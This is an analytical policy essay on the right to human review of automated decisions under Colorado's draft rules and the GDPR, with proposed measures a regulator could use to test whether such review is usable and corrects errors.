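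The organisation must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and answer it within 45 days of receiving it. Where possible, it must also suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. A suspension could keep a tenant in her flat or a customer's bank account open. It would do much less for someone refused a loan, because suspending the refusal would not provide the money. At best, the lender could hold the interest rate they had applied for.

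"Whenever feasible", the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or someone who works under that person. Reviewers must be trained in the subject and in how the system uses information. Managers may not steer them, and the organisation must protect them from retaliation. Reviewers may not use automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. These rules cover much of the authority, information and competence that a meaningful review needs, but they set no minimum time for it.

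The reply must give the result, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the person's evidence. The organisation must also record who reviewed the case, their training and authority, when they worked on it, what evidence they had and why they reached their decision. The timestamps would show if a reviewer had confirmed refusals after four seconds, and a regulator could use such records as data.

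### The October draft and the start date

The department published an interim draft on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed some of the changes and opposed others. The Chamber says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the start date is unchanged and the section on human review still goes further than the statute. People can obtain their scores but can't have them corrected. If other companies hold the relevant data, the organisation has 15 days to send the person a list of them all, with instructions for contacting each one. This would tell the borrower whether to write to the credit agency, though she might then have to write several letters instead of one.

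A more important change affects who has the right to human review. In August the department proposed two tests for when software has too little effect on a decision for the right to apply. The first required the effect to be trivial. The second, which the department chose in October, requires only that other factors played a significantly larger role. Organisations had lobbied for the second test. The lenders' group AFSA (2026) wrote that lenders often refuse people because of a fixed rule, such as a minimum credit score, and objected that the second test's criteria for showing that software had little effect focused on human judgment. The October draft lets organisations use consistently applied cut-offs as evidence that the software did not materially influence the outcome.

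Suppose the lender refuses the borrower because her score is 540 and its cut-off is 560. It could argue that the refusal came from its own cut-off, and that she therefore has no right to a review. The argument is weak if software produced the score, since the cut-off only turns that score into a refusal. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to separate the score from the decision. But Colorado's attorney general has not yet said how the rule would apply to a case like hers, and the Chamber wants threshold checks excluded from the Act.

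The attorney general had apparently not issued final rules by late November. The law firm Davis Polk says the Act takes effect on 1 January only if the rules are finished by then, but the attorney general's website gives the date without that condition.

A lawsuit adds some uncertainty. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April over the earlier law. The legislature has since replaced that law, and a case about the old one would not automatically block the new one. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups were still asking for more time at the October hearing, so they were evidently not relying on the lawsuit to provide it.

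Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A lender with a confusing form therefore has little to fear during that period. The Chamber replied that such a promise doesn't bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

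### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The Act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse an organisation from the whole procedure. The August draft lists the factors to consider: the type of review, how serious and reversible the harm is, what examining the evidence would add, the organisation's size and capacity, the extra cost and technical difficulty, and whether qualified reviewers are available. No single factor is decisive, and the organisation must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

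If the outcome is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The organisation can rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The last ground is a problem because an organisation usually has to review a case to know whether a review could change the outcome. An organisation that is sure its software is right could also use this ground to refuse people who think the software made a mistake.

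The draft tests the standard on a property company that uses software to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants. The software predicts that one tenant will not pay, and the company ends her lease. She asks for her data and finds that they list violations of her rental agreement but omit that an investigation cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would be useless because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence. The draft treats the loss of her home as the denial of a basic need and presumes that the review is reasonable. It doesn't discuss whether losing a lease is irreversible, though a landlord would surely dispute that it is.

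In a second version, the data are correct and the tenant has no violations and has always paid on time. The reviewer then has to examine the software, and the company would find it very hard to show that an audit was unreasonable. The reviewer must judge the tenant's evidence afresh only if the company cannot correct a faulty system. This order is expensive because auditing a supplier's model might take weeks and require skills that few property companies have, whereas a reviewer could read two years of rent payments in ten minutes. An audit might help other tenants, but this tenant would get a quicker answer if the reviewer started with her payments.

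The third example is much less demanding. A customer applies for a shop's credit card at the till, the software refuses her, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that her credit score was below the minimum and confirms the refusal, without having to look at the evidence behind the score. Yet the draft defines a meaningful review as one that "could change" the outcome, and this review could do that only if the software had malfunctioned.

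One defense of the example is that little is at stake and the customer has not disputed anything in particular. If she had written that somebody else's debt had lowered her score, the draft would probably require the reviewer to consider her evidence. But then the quality of her review depends on what she knows to write. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on the October draft, shows how much it matters what reasons people are given for a decision. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, while one who learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve can check whether that is right.

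### Objections from business

The businesses object mainly to the volume of reviews. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asked the department to let organisations refuse reviews of high-volume decisions such as credit-card denials, provided they tell people which criteria led to the refusal. In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA also argues that compulsory human review of lending decisions cannot be commercially reasonable, and asks the department to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care.

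But the cost depends on how many people ask for a review, which may be a small share of those refused. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year and each review costs €50. If 11.5 percent of those refused asked for a review, which is the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, the lender would spend €57,500 a year, or €5.75 per refusal. High volume is also a poor reason to have no review, because a system that makes more decisions can make more mistakes. SIFMA has a better case for decisions where little is at stake, but the draft already takes the size of the harm into account.

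Before the draft came out, the tech-industry association CCIA made a stronger argument about volume in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026): if shift changes and other routine decisions count as adverse outcomes, employers will have to send huge numbers of notices, each with a right to request review, and people with serious cases will get less attention. The office closures in the US disability programme show that crowding can deter people who are entitled to help. But most people would probably ignore a notice about a changed shift, and too high a threshold would remove the right to review from people whose hours, and therefore pay, depend on those decisions.

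The organisations also claim that the draft goes beyond the Act. Their strongest argument concerns the suspension of adverse outcomes. SIFMA points out that the Act lets people request a review but does not require an organisation to suspend its decision while they wait. Crenshaw (2026) adds in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, an earlier letter for the Chamber, that a landlord might have to delay ending a lease for 45 days, and that a person could prolong a suspension by sending one correction after another. A limit on repeated requests, like the GDPR's exception for excessive ones, would deal with the second problem, but protecting the tenant means delaying the landlord.

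The Chamber's argument about reviewers is less convincing. The Chamber contends that the Act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but according to the draft, the Act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence. The Chamber also contends that a small business may have nobody independent, but the draft describes the duty to use an independent reviewer as applying only where feasible.

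The ban on automated help is harder to defend as written. The Chamber calls it extremely costly for organisations with thousands of cases and argues that reviewers should be able to use tools. The experiment with radiologists is a good reason not to show reviewers another software recommendation, but it doesn't justify banning software that would shorten the queue by collecting the borrower's records. Banning only recommendations would keep most of the benefit at a lower cost.

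The Chamber is also right to object to the sentence in the August draft according to which a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". This implies that a reviewer who confirms a decision has not done the job properly. An organisation could then reverse some correct decisions to look conscientious.

By contrast, SIFMA supports the 10-day and 45-day limits, which match what financial firms already do, and this suggests the limits would change little. The lender can take 30 days to send the notice and another 45 to answer, so a borrower who asks for a review on the day she learns of her right may still wait 75 days after the decision. The Chamber also wants the option of an extension for complex cases.

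### Objections from consumer groups

Consumer groups worry more about the people the rules leave out. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a joint comment from July by a privacy organisation, a consumer federation and a children's group, argued that a final human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision. It also called for notices detailed enough to show people which data to challenge, because a vague notice can be as useless as no notice. The August draft met much of the demand for detailed notices. The October draft may have weakened protection against rubber-stamping, since organisations can now point to a human's independent review to argue that the Act does not apply. The effect will depend on whether the attorney general asks for evidence of that review, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

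The groups also proposed that the affected person, rather than the organisation, should judge whether an outcome is adverse. This would prevent a lender from describing a smaller loan than the person requested as a success. But the rule would be difficult to apply, because the organisation has to decide whom to notify before hearing from anyone. An objective test that compares the outcome with what the person applied for would be easier to apply.

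At the October hearing, a lawyer from EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let organisations avoid responsibility for harm. The Act limits what the attorney general can do about this. Even if the rules on forms and links were perfect, the borrower would have no right to sue and would get a review only if it was commercially reasonable.

### Reaching a person in customer service

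Some customer service laws limit how long customers wait for a human. Spain's Law 10/2025 covers large companies and providers of certain basic services, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. They may not rely on automated systems alone if a customer asks for a person, and must answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average. They have 15 working days to resolve most complaints. In Portugal, a 2009 decree limits the wait on certain helplines to 60 seconds, after which the company must offer to call back within two working days. Brazil's 2022 decree on federally regulated services requires companies to have people answering the phone for at least eight hours a day and to respond to complaints within seven days.

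These limits are far shorter than the GDPR's month or Colorado's 45 days, and a regulator can use phone records to check whether companies meet them. But answering a call takes much less work than reading a credit file. After two minutes, a borrower in Madrid might reach an employee who can see only that her application failed, and the lender would have met the target without reviewing anything. A company can also meet a target for answered calls more easily if its phone number is hard to find, because fewer people will call.

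The two kinds of law would work better together. With both, a borrower could within minutes reach someone who had to register her request for review, tell her what evidence to send and give her a date for the answer. Similar help by phone substantially raised enrolment in Pennsylvania's food-assistance experiment. Neither the GDPR nor Colorado's draft requires organisations to offer such help.

### Costs that remain

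A better web page cannot remove most of the remaining burdens. The borrower may still have to pay for a copy of an old contract or take a morning off to get it. Neither system entitles her to compensation for going without a car while she waits, and neither requires the lender to remind her if she leaves the form half finished or to tell her how often reviews succeed. Colorado's draft forbids retaliation, but that may not reassure an employee who has to ask her own employer for a review.

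| Step | GDPR | Colorado's August draft | Cost that neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that software decided | General information in advance, details on request | Notice within 30 days of the decision | Not knowing until the notice arrives |
| Learning the reasons | Explanation on request | Principal reasons in the notice | Working out what would have changed the result |
| Finding the route | General duty to facilitate requests | Direct link in the notice | Needing a person's help to use it |
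| Proving identity | Extra proof only if there are reasonable doubts | No fee and no new account | Worry about sending private documents |
| Gathering evidence | Access to her own data | Access, and sometimes her word is enough | Time and money spent getting records from others |
| Sending the request | Normally free | Any hour, few steps | Putting it off or forgetting |
| Waiting while the decision stands | One month, or up to three | 45 days, with the outcome suspended where possible | Losses during the wait |
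| Getting a reply | Reasons if the organisation refuses to act | Reasons specific to her evidence | Effort of challenging a poor review |

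## How a regulator could measure whether human review is usable

A lender could meet every rule on links, fees and deadlines and still correct few of its mistakes. An inspector can test whether the link in a refusal email works, but a regulator has to measure results to learn whether borrowers use it and whether reviewers ever change a decision.

A regulator needs to know whether an ordinary person with a good case gets a correct answer in time and at a bearable cost. It must define these terms before it collects any data. An ordinary person is someone who is neither a lawyer nor the employee who designed the form. For a person refused a car loan, a case is good if the lender's own criteria, applied to the true facts, would have led to approval. An answer is in time if it arrives before the seller sells the car to someone else. A cost is bearable if it is small relative to what is at stake.

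### Walking through the procedure

In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein proposed that companies and public bodies regularly list the friction they impose and decide what to remove. The government of New South Wales, in Australia, turned this idea into a method for its agencies. Auditors choose a procedure and list every step a user has to take. They estimate the time and money each step takes, rate how the user experiences it, and pick the worst obstacles to fix. *Fixing frictions*, a 2024 OECD report, describes how government teams in several countries tried the method on their own services.

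An auditor would open a lender's refusal email on an ordinary phone and record each action until a reviewer replied. The audit might show that a request takes 95 minutes, including 35 spent retyping details from the loan application. The auditor would then ask whom each action protects, and would mark the retyping as sludge because it protects no one.

A sludge audit is inexpensive, and the organisation can use it to identify what to change. But the auditor already knows that the right exists and isn't worried about losing a car, so the audit will understate the procedure's burden on a borrower. An organisation that audits itself may also be too lenient. The method is also much better at assessing the process of reaching a reviewer than at assessing the review itself.

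### Counting hours and asking people

Since the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, American federal agencies have estimated how many hours their paperwork takes. Before an agency asks the same questions of ten or more people, it normally has to estimate the time they will need, invite comments and get approval from the White House budget office. Agencies calculate the estimate by multiplying the time per form by the number of forms. Sunstein's total of 9.78 billion hours for 2015 comes from these estimates.

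The total hours people spend on completed requests for review is a poor measure of whether they can use the right, because it falls when people give up. If 1,000 borrowers spend two hours each on a request, the total is 2,000 hours. If the lender then makes the form so long that it takes five hours and only 100 people finish, the total is 500 hours, and the burden seems to have fallen by three-quarters. A regulator should therefore ask for the hours per completed request and the number of people who started a request but did not finish it.

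Counting hours also misses confusion and stress. In 2022 the budget office told agencies to consider the effort of learning how a process works and the psychological burden it creates. Surveys are the usual way to measure both. Since 2015 Germany's Federal Statistical Office has repeatedly surveyed people who have been through events such as unemployment or the birth of a child. It asks how satisfied they were with the authorities they dealt with, including the waiting times and how easy the forms were to understand.

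The regulator should sample from the list of everyone the organisation refused. A survey of people who asked for a review would leave out those who didn't know they could, who were the largest group among the airport travellers who had not tried to opt out. It is better to ask borrowers what they think they can do about the refusal before mentioning human review. An interviewer who starts with "Did you know you could request a human review?" has already told them about it, and some people will say yes to avoid looking ignorant.

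### Sending test requests

Van Kempen and colleagues studied data brokers by sending them test requests. Testers follow a script, time each step and keep every reply. They can also detect unequal treatment by comparing the replies to identical requests from people who differ in one respect. For a study published in 2013, the US housing department paid for more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, each comparing a white tester with a minority tester. Agents mentioned roughly 11 percent fewer homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters. A renter would seldom notice this alone, because an agent who mentions eight homes instead of nine still seems helpful.

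Human review is harder to test than a request to delete data, because the tester needs a real refusal to contest. An invented borrower has no credit file, and lying on a loan application may be a crime. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would also let an organisation turn down a request for data or a correction if it had a documented, good-faith belief that the request was fraudulent. This protection is sensible, but organisations could use it to turn down testers' requests.

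The regulator could instead recruit people whom lenders have just refused, and pay them to keep a diary while they request a review. Their files and worries would be real. Being paid would probably make them persist longer than most people, so their completion rate would be too high, but their diaries would still show where they got stuck and how long they waited.

To test reviewers, a regulator needs cases with a known answer. With the agreement of the lender's management, it could mix files containing deliberate mistakes in with the real requests, much as the EDPS recommends for keeping reviewers alert. If reviewers corrected 12 of 30 planted mistakes, their correction rate would be 40 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent, but even 59 percent would contradict a lender's claim that its reviewers catch nearly every mistake.

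### Reading the logs

An organisation's own records can cover every request, while testers produce dozens of cases. Only internal records show facts like the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported at Cigna. Many organisations record little about how people decide beyond how long they take. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about recruitment, Staney (2026) cannot remember anyone in 20 years asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, and says firms measured only how fast recruiters worked.

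Colorado's August draft would require much fuller records, including the reviewer's training, the times of the review and written reasons. But it asks for the evidence "available to the reviewer", a requirement a lender could meet by listing documents nobody opened. In its comment on the rules, Contestability proposed recording what reviewers actually considered. Software could log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, although this wouldn't prove that the reviewer read them.

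The draft also requires this record only when the organisation carries out a meaningful review. The records would not include a borrower who gives up at the identity check, or one whose request a call-centre agent treated as a general question. A regulator with just these records would know only how the lender handled the requests it accepted.

### A short set of measures

The following measures cover most of what the methods can find out:

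| Measure | Formula | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Refused people who know they can ask ÷ all refused people surveyed | Survey |
| Completion of a step | People who finish the step ÷ people who start it | Logs and volunteers' diaries |
| Time to a human | Days from the request to a reviewer's answer, as a median and a 90th percentile | Logs and tests |
| Out-of-pocket cost | Fees, copies, postage, travel and lost pay, per request | Survey and diaries |
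| Reversal rate | Reviews that change the decision ÷ completed reviews | Logs |
| Gap between groups | Any of these measures for one group minus the same measure for another | Survey and paired tests |
| Share of errors corrected | Wrong decisions put right through review ÷ all wrong decisions | Logs and a random sample |

A regulator needs both the median wait and the 90th percentile, because the median can hide some very long waits. If ten borrowers wait 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 40 and 60 days, the median is 4 days but the 90th percentile is 40. The regulator must also include requests that are still open. If the lender never answered the last two borrowers and left them out of its figures, its longest wait would appear to be 6 days.

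A review can cost a borrower money even when the lender charges nothing. She may lose a morning's pay to fetch an old contract, for example, and only she can tell the regulator how much she lost. The average cost should also include people who gave up because of the expense, or the most expensive procedures will look cheaper than they are.

Comparing applicants by ethnicity or disability is difficult because lenders often don't have this information, and European law restricts its collection. The regulator can more easily compare people who applied by phone with those who applied online, or people who write in a second language with native speakers. It also needs enough cases. If 14 of 20 native speakers and 10 of 20 second-language writers completed a step, the gap of 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

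### The share of errors corrected

A regulator can calculate every measure in the table except the last from a survey and records of people who used the procedure or tried to. The last measure, the share of errors corrected, also depends on people who were wrongly refused and did not ask for a review. Request logs omit these people, which is why appeal figures leave such wide bounds on the error rate. To find them, the regulator has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

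In a hypothetical case, a lender refuses 10,000 applications in a year. It reviews 100 of these refusals at the applicants' request and reverses 60, a reversal rate of 60 percent. The regulator picks 400 of the other 9,900 refusals at random and has experts re-examine them. The experts find that 36 of the 400, or 9 percent, were wrong.

If 9 percent of all 9,900 unreviewed refusals were wrong, that would be about 891 errors. With the 60 that the lender corrected, there were about 951 errors in total, so

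share of errors corrected = 60 ÷ (60 + 891) ≈ 6 percent.

A lender can reverse 60 percent of the decisions it reviews and still leave about 15 borrowers wrongly denied a loan for every one whose denial it corrects. A high reversal rate can therefore make a review procedure seem more generous than it is.

The error rate in a sample varies by chance, so the regulator should publish a range. With 36 errors in 400 files, the usual 95 percent range runs from about 6.2 to 11.8 percent. At those rates, between 613 and 1,169 errors remain uncorrected, and the procedure corrects roughly 5 to 9 percent of all errors. The uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion, because even at 9 percent the procedure misses more than nine in ten errors.

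The calculation assumes that all 60 reversals and all 40 confirmed refusals were correct. Experts could check those 100 files as well. If 10 of the 40 confirmed refusals were wrong, the total would rise to 961 errors, but the share would still be about 6 percent because unreviewed files far outnumber reviewed ones.

A sample of 400 gives a less precise estimate of the share of errors corrected when errors are rare. If the experts found only 2 wrong refusals, the best estimate would be about 50 uncorrected errors and a share corrected of 55 percent, but the range for that share would be about 25 to 91 percent. The regulator could tell that the lender made few mistakes but not how well its review corrected them.

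The regulator can learn more from the same number of files by checking a larger share of those where mistakes are likely. Suppose 1,900 of the unreviewed refusals had scores just below the cut-off. The experts check 200 of these and find 50 errors, then check 200 of the other 8,000 and find 10. The estimate is 475 errors near the cut-off and 400 elsewhere, or 875 in total. Pooling the two samples would overstate the total at 1,485, because it would apply the combined error rate of 15 percent (60 in 400) to all 9,900 files.

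### Who decides what was wrong

The whole calculation depends on the experts who call a refusal right or wrong. The most practical standard for them to use is the lender's own written criteria, applied to the true facts. They can't check whether the borrower would have repaid, because nobody finds out how a refused borrower would have behaved. But a refusal can follow the lender's criteria perfectly and still be unfair, for example if its model marks people down for having returned from abroad. To test the criteria, the lender would have to grant loans to a random group of people it would normally refuse and see how many repaid, which could be expensive for the lender and harmful to those who fell into debt.

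Experts who see only the lender's file will miss many errors. A file that lists a debt belonging to someone else with the same name, for instance, may look consistent. In the example, perhaps 14 of the 36 errors were visible in the file, and the experts found the other 22 only by contacting the borrowers. An audit of files alone would then have put the error rate at 3.5 percent and the share of errors corrected at about 15 percent, more than twice the real share. The regulator should therefore pay for the experts to phone borrowers as well as read their files.

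Experts also sometimes call correct refusals wrong. If only 2 percent of refusals were wrong, and the experts caught them all but also called 5 percent of the correct refusals wrong, they would report an error rate of 6.9 percent, and most of the refusals they called wrong would be correct. Two experts should judge each file separately, without seeing the score or each other's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the lender's criteria may be too vague for anyone to call a particular refusal wrong.

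The lender shouldn't choose these experts, because it benefits when they find fewer errors, and neither should a campaign group that wants them to find more. A regulator could appoint them from a list that both sides have accepted and publish a selection of their judgments with the names removed, so that outsiders could see how strict the experts were.

### How organisations could game the measures

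Once a regulator publishes a figure or attaches a penalty to it, organisations have a reason to improve the figure in the cheapest way. The cheapest way to raise the reversal rate is to give in on small cases. A shop that receives 60 complaints about €20 refunds and 40 about €4,000 purchases could grant only the €20 refunds. Its reversal rate would be 60 percent, but it would return less than 1 percent of the money in dispute.

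An organisation can shorten the median time to a human review by having reviewers confirm every refusal within a minute without really examining the case. It can also choose what counts as a request. For example, a lender might file a borrower's message, "I don't understand this, please look again," as an enquiry and send a standard reply. The log then includes only people whose wording the lender recognised as a request, and they are also likely to have the best-prepared cases.

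Testers can help a regulator detect relabelling because it knows exactly which requests they sent. If 20 testers ask a lender to look again at a decision and only 4 of their requests appear in its log of review requests, the lender is probably relabelling most real requests too. But an organisation can recognise testers by their invented names, new email addresses and identical wording, and then treat them better than everyone else.

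Colorado's final rules may give employers another target. According to Staney, the rules adopted in November presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the person deciding saw it. To rebut that presumption, an employer can include decisions that went against the software in its evidence. Such decisions are relevant because a recruiter who never disagrees with the software may not be thinking. But a recruiter could also build up a record of disagreement without changing who gets an interview, by swapping the candidates in ninth and tenth place every week and interviewing neither.

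No measure is immune, so a regulator should pair each one with another that gets worse, or stops matching, when an organisation games the first:

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Where the trick shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Give in on small cases | Reversals by amount of money at stake |
| Time to a human | Confirm refusals without reading the file | Planted mistakes that reviewers fail to correct |
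| Completion rate | File unclear requests as enquiries | Test requests missing from the log |
| Results of test requests | Recognise the testers and serve them first | Testers get answers much faster than other people |
| Disagreement with the software | Overrule it where nothing depends on it | Outcomes that changed because of the disagreement |
| Share of errors corrected | Tidy up the files before the audit | Earlier copies of the files, which the regulator has secured |

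To protect the random sample, the regulator should draw it from a complete list of refusals, which the lender should hand over before it knows which files the experts will check. Even an honest lender could raise its share of errors corrected by making many obvious mistakes and quickly correcting them. It would score well while wasting a great deal of its customers' time, so the regulator should publish the error rate next to the share corrected.

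### Thresholds, small organisations and cost

A pass mark, such as correcting half of all errors, would ignore how many people are left with the wrong answer. A lender that makes 10 errors in 10,000 refusals and corrects one would fail, although only 9 people are left with the wrong answer, while a lender that makes 1,000 errors and corrects 500 would pass with 500 people left. A minimum reversal rate would be worse, because an accurate lender could reach it only by reversing correct decisions.

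Thresholds are safer for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether an organization broke the rules. A regulator might open an inquiry if more than 5 percent of unreviewed refusals were wrong and review corrected less than a quarter of all errors, though these numbers are a matter of judgment. Time limits are the exception, and missing one can count as a breach, because a fixed limit is easy to understand and a late answer can be useless even if it is right.

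Large organisations can afford the random sample. If an expert's work on one file costs €50, as a review did in the earlier examples, having two experts check 400 files would cost €40,000. Precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a lender with 10,000 refusals a year and one with a million could use the same number of files, at €4 per refusal for the first and 4 cents for the second. Phone calls and disputed files would cost extra. Greater precision is expensive because halving the range takes four times as many files.

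The same approach makes little sense for a lender with 200 refusals a year, because having two experts check every file would cost €20,000, or €100 per refusal. Exempting small organisations entirely would leave their customers unprotected, so the regulator could pool their files instead. If 20 small lenders buy the same scoring software, the regulator could check 20 files from each. The combined result would show whether the software and the usual procedure work, but not which lender is worst. A few inexpensive test requests could help identify that lender.

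Business groups will reasonably want to know the total cost in advance. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. Five days is a short time to notice that option, and the state could have done the analysis without a request. An analysis should also count the losses of people who receive wrong decisions, which requires estimating how many such people there are.

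### What regulators can already demand

European data-protection authorities have most of the powers they would need. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can demand information from an organisation, audit it and enter its premises. They can also order it to change its procedure, or ban the processing. The European Data Protection Board lists Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis of the Dutch fine on Uber, so an authority can already punish both unlawful automated decisions and poor information about them. In September 2026 the Board adopted guidelines on how authorities should use fines in relation to their other corrective powers. If a lender has a six-week queue for human review, an order to clear it may help borrowers more than a fine.

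The main difficulty is getting data, because the GDPR contains no specific duty to log requests for human review step by step or to publish how many succeed. An authority can ask an organisation for figures, but the organisation may never have collected them. The authority could order it to start, wait a year and then compare. This would be slow, though faster than the Uber case, which took six years.

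A regulator in Colorado would start with better records, because the August draft requires organisations to document each review. According to Davis Polk, developers must also keep records of system versions and changes for at least three years. If a lender's error rate jumped in March, an investigator could check whether the developer had updated the software in February.

But a lender would only have to keep its review records, not send them to anyone. The attorney general would have to ask for them, probably after complaints, and people who don't know their rights seldom complain. The draft allows, but does not require, an organisation to tell people the five most common results of its software and how many people received each. By contrast, Colorado's new chatbot law requires operators to file an annual report with the state's attorney general, who may require it to include additional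 measures of their safeguards. A similar report on human review could fit on one page, listing the number of refusals, requests for review, completed reviews and reversals, along with the waiting times.

According to Staney, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. The adopted text keeps the draft's deadlines of 10 and 45 days. Staney also reports that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's lawsuit. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. Any set of measures would therefore have to account for decisions other than refusals, such as sending an overdue debt to a collector, where a correct answer after 45 days may come too late to prevent the first phone calls to the borrower.

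### The 2027 European action on recruitment

Europe's data-protection authorities will soon have a chance to try some of these methods. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools that screen candidates, as the subject of its next coordinated enforcement action. The action will begin during 2027 and focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Each national authority can decide whether to take part.

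The action on recruitment will be the sixth under the framework the EDPB set up in October 2020. Earlier actions dealt with cloud services in the public sector, data-protection officers, the right of access and the right to erasure. According to Europrivacy's *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure*, the board picked erasure partly because people use that right often and frequently complain about it. Complaints are a less reliable reason for choosing a topic when most people can't tell that software rejected them, so it is encouraging that the board chose recruitment.

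The authorities have not announced their method. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, an article from a company that sells privacy-management software, predicts a questionnaire or an audit guide. It says authorities may gather facts, open new investigations or continue old ones. A questionnaire alone would have the same main weakness as the exercise on access, which relied on organisations' own answers. Almost any employer can truthfully write that a recruiter makes the final decision.

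Privacy Track suggests looking at what reviewers do, including how often they depart from the software's recommendation and how long they spend reviewing. It also points out that a tool can decide an application without rejecting it, by leaving low-ranked candidates out of the list a recruiter normally sees. An employer might receive 1,000 applications, have a recruiter read the top 50 and record no automated rejections. Regulators should therefore ask how many applications no human opened.

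The authorities could then ask experienced recruiters to read a random 200 of the 950 unopened applications without seeing the ranking. If 10 were at least as strong as the weakest candidate whom the employer invited to interview, about 48 of the 950 applicants probably lost a fair chance. There was only one job, so they could not all have got it, but the authorities would have an estimate of how many good candidates the software had hidden, which they could not get by counting complaints.

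An authority could test the rest of the procedure by having 100 rejected candidates, with their agreement, ask the employers what data they used and then request human intervention. It would record how many got an answer, how long the answer took, and whether the explanation matched what the employer had told applicants beforehand. It could also check whether anyone reconsidered each application before the job was filled.

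Authorities join voluntarily and can choose which employers to examine, so their combined results won't describe European employers in general unless the authorities pick at least some employers at random. The action on erasure began in 2025, and the board adopted its report in February 2026. On a similar schedule, the results on recruitment would appear in early 2028.
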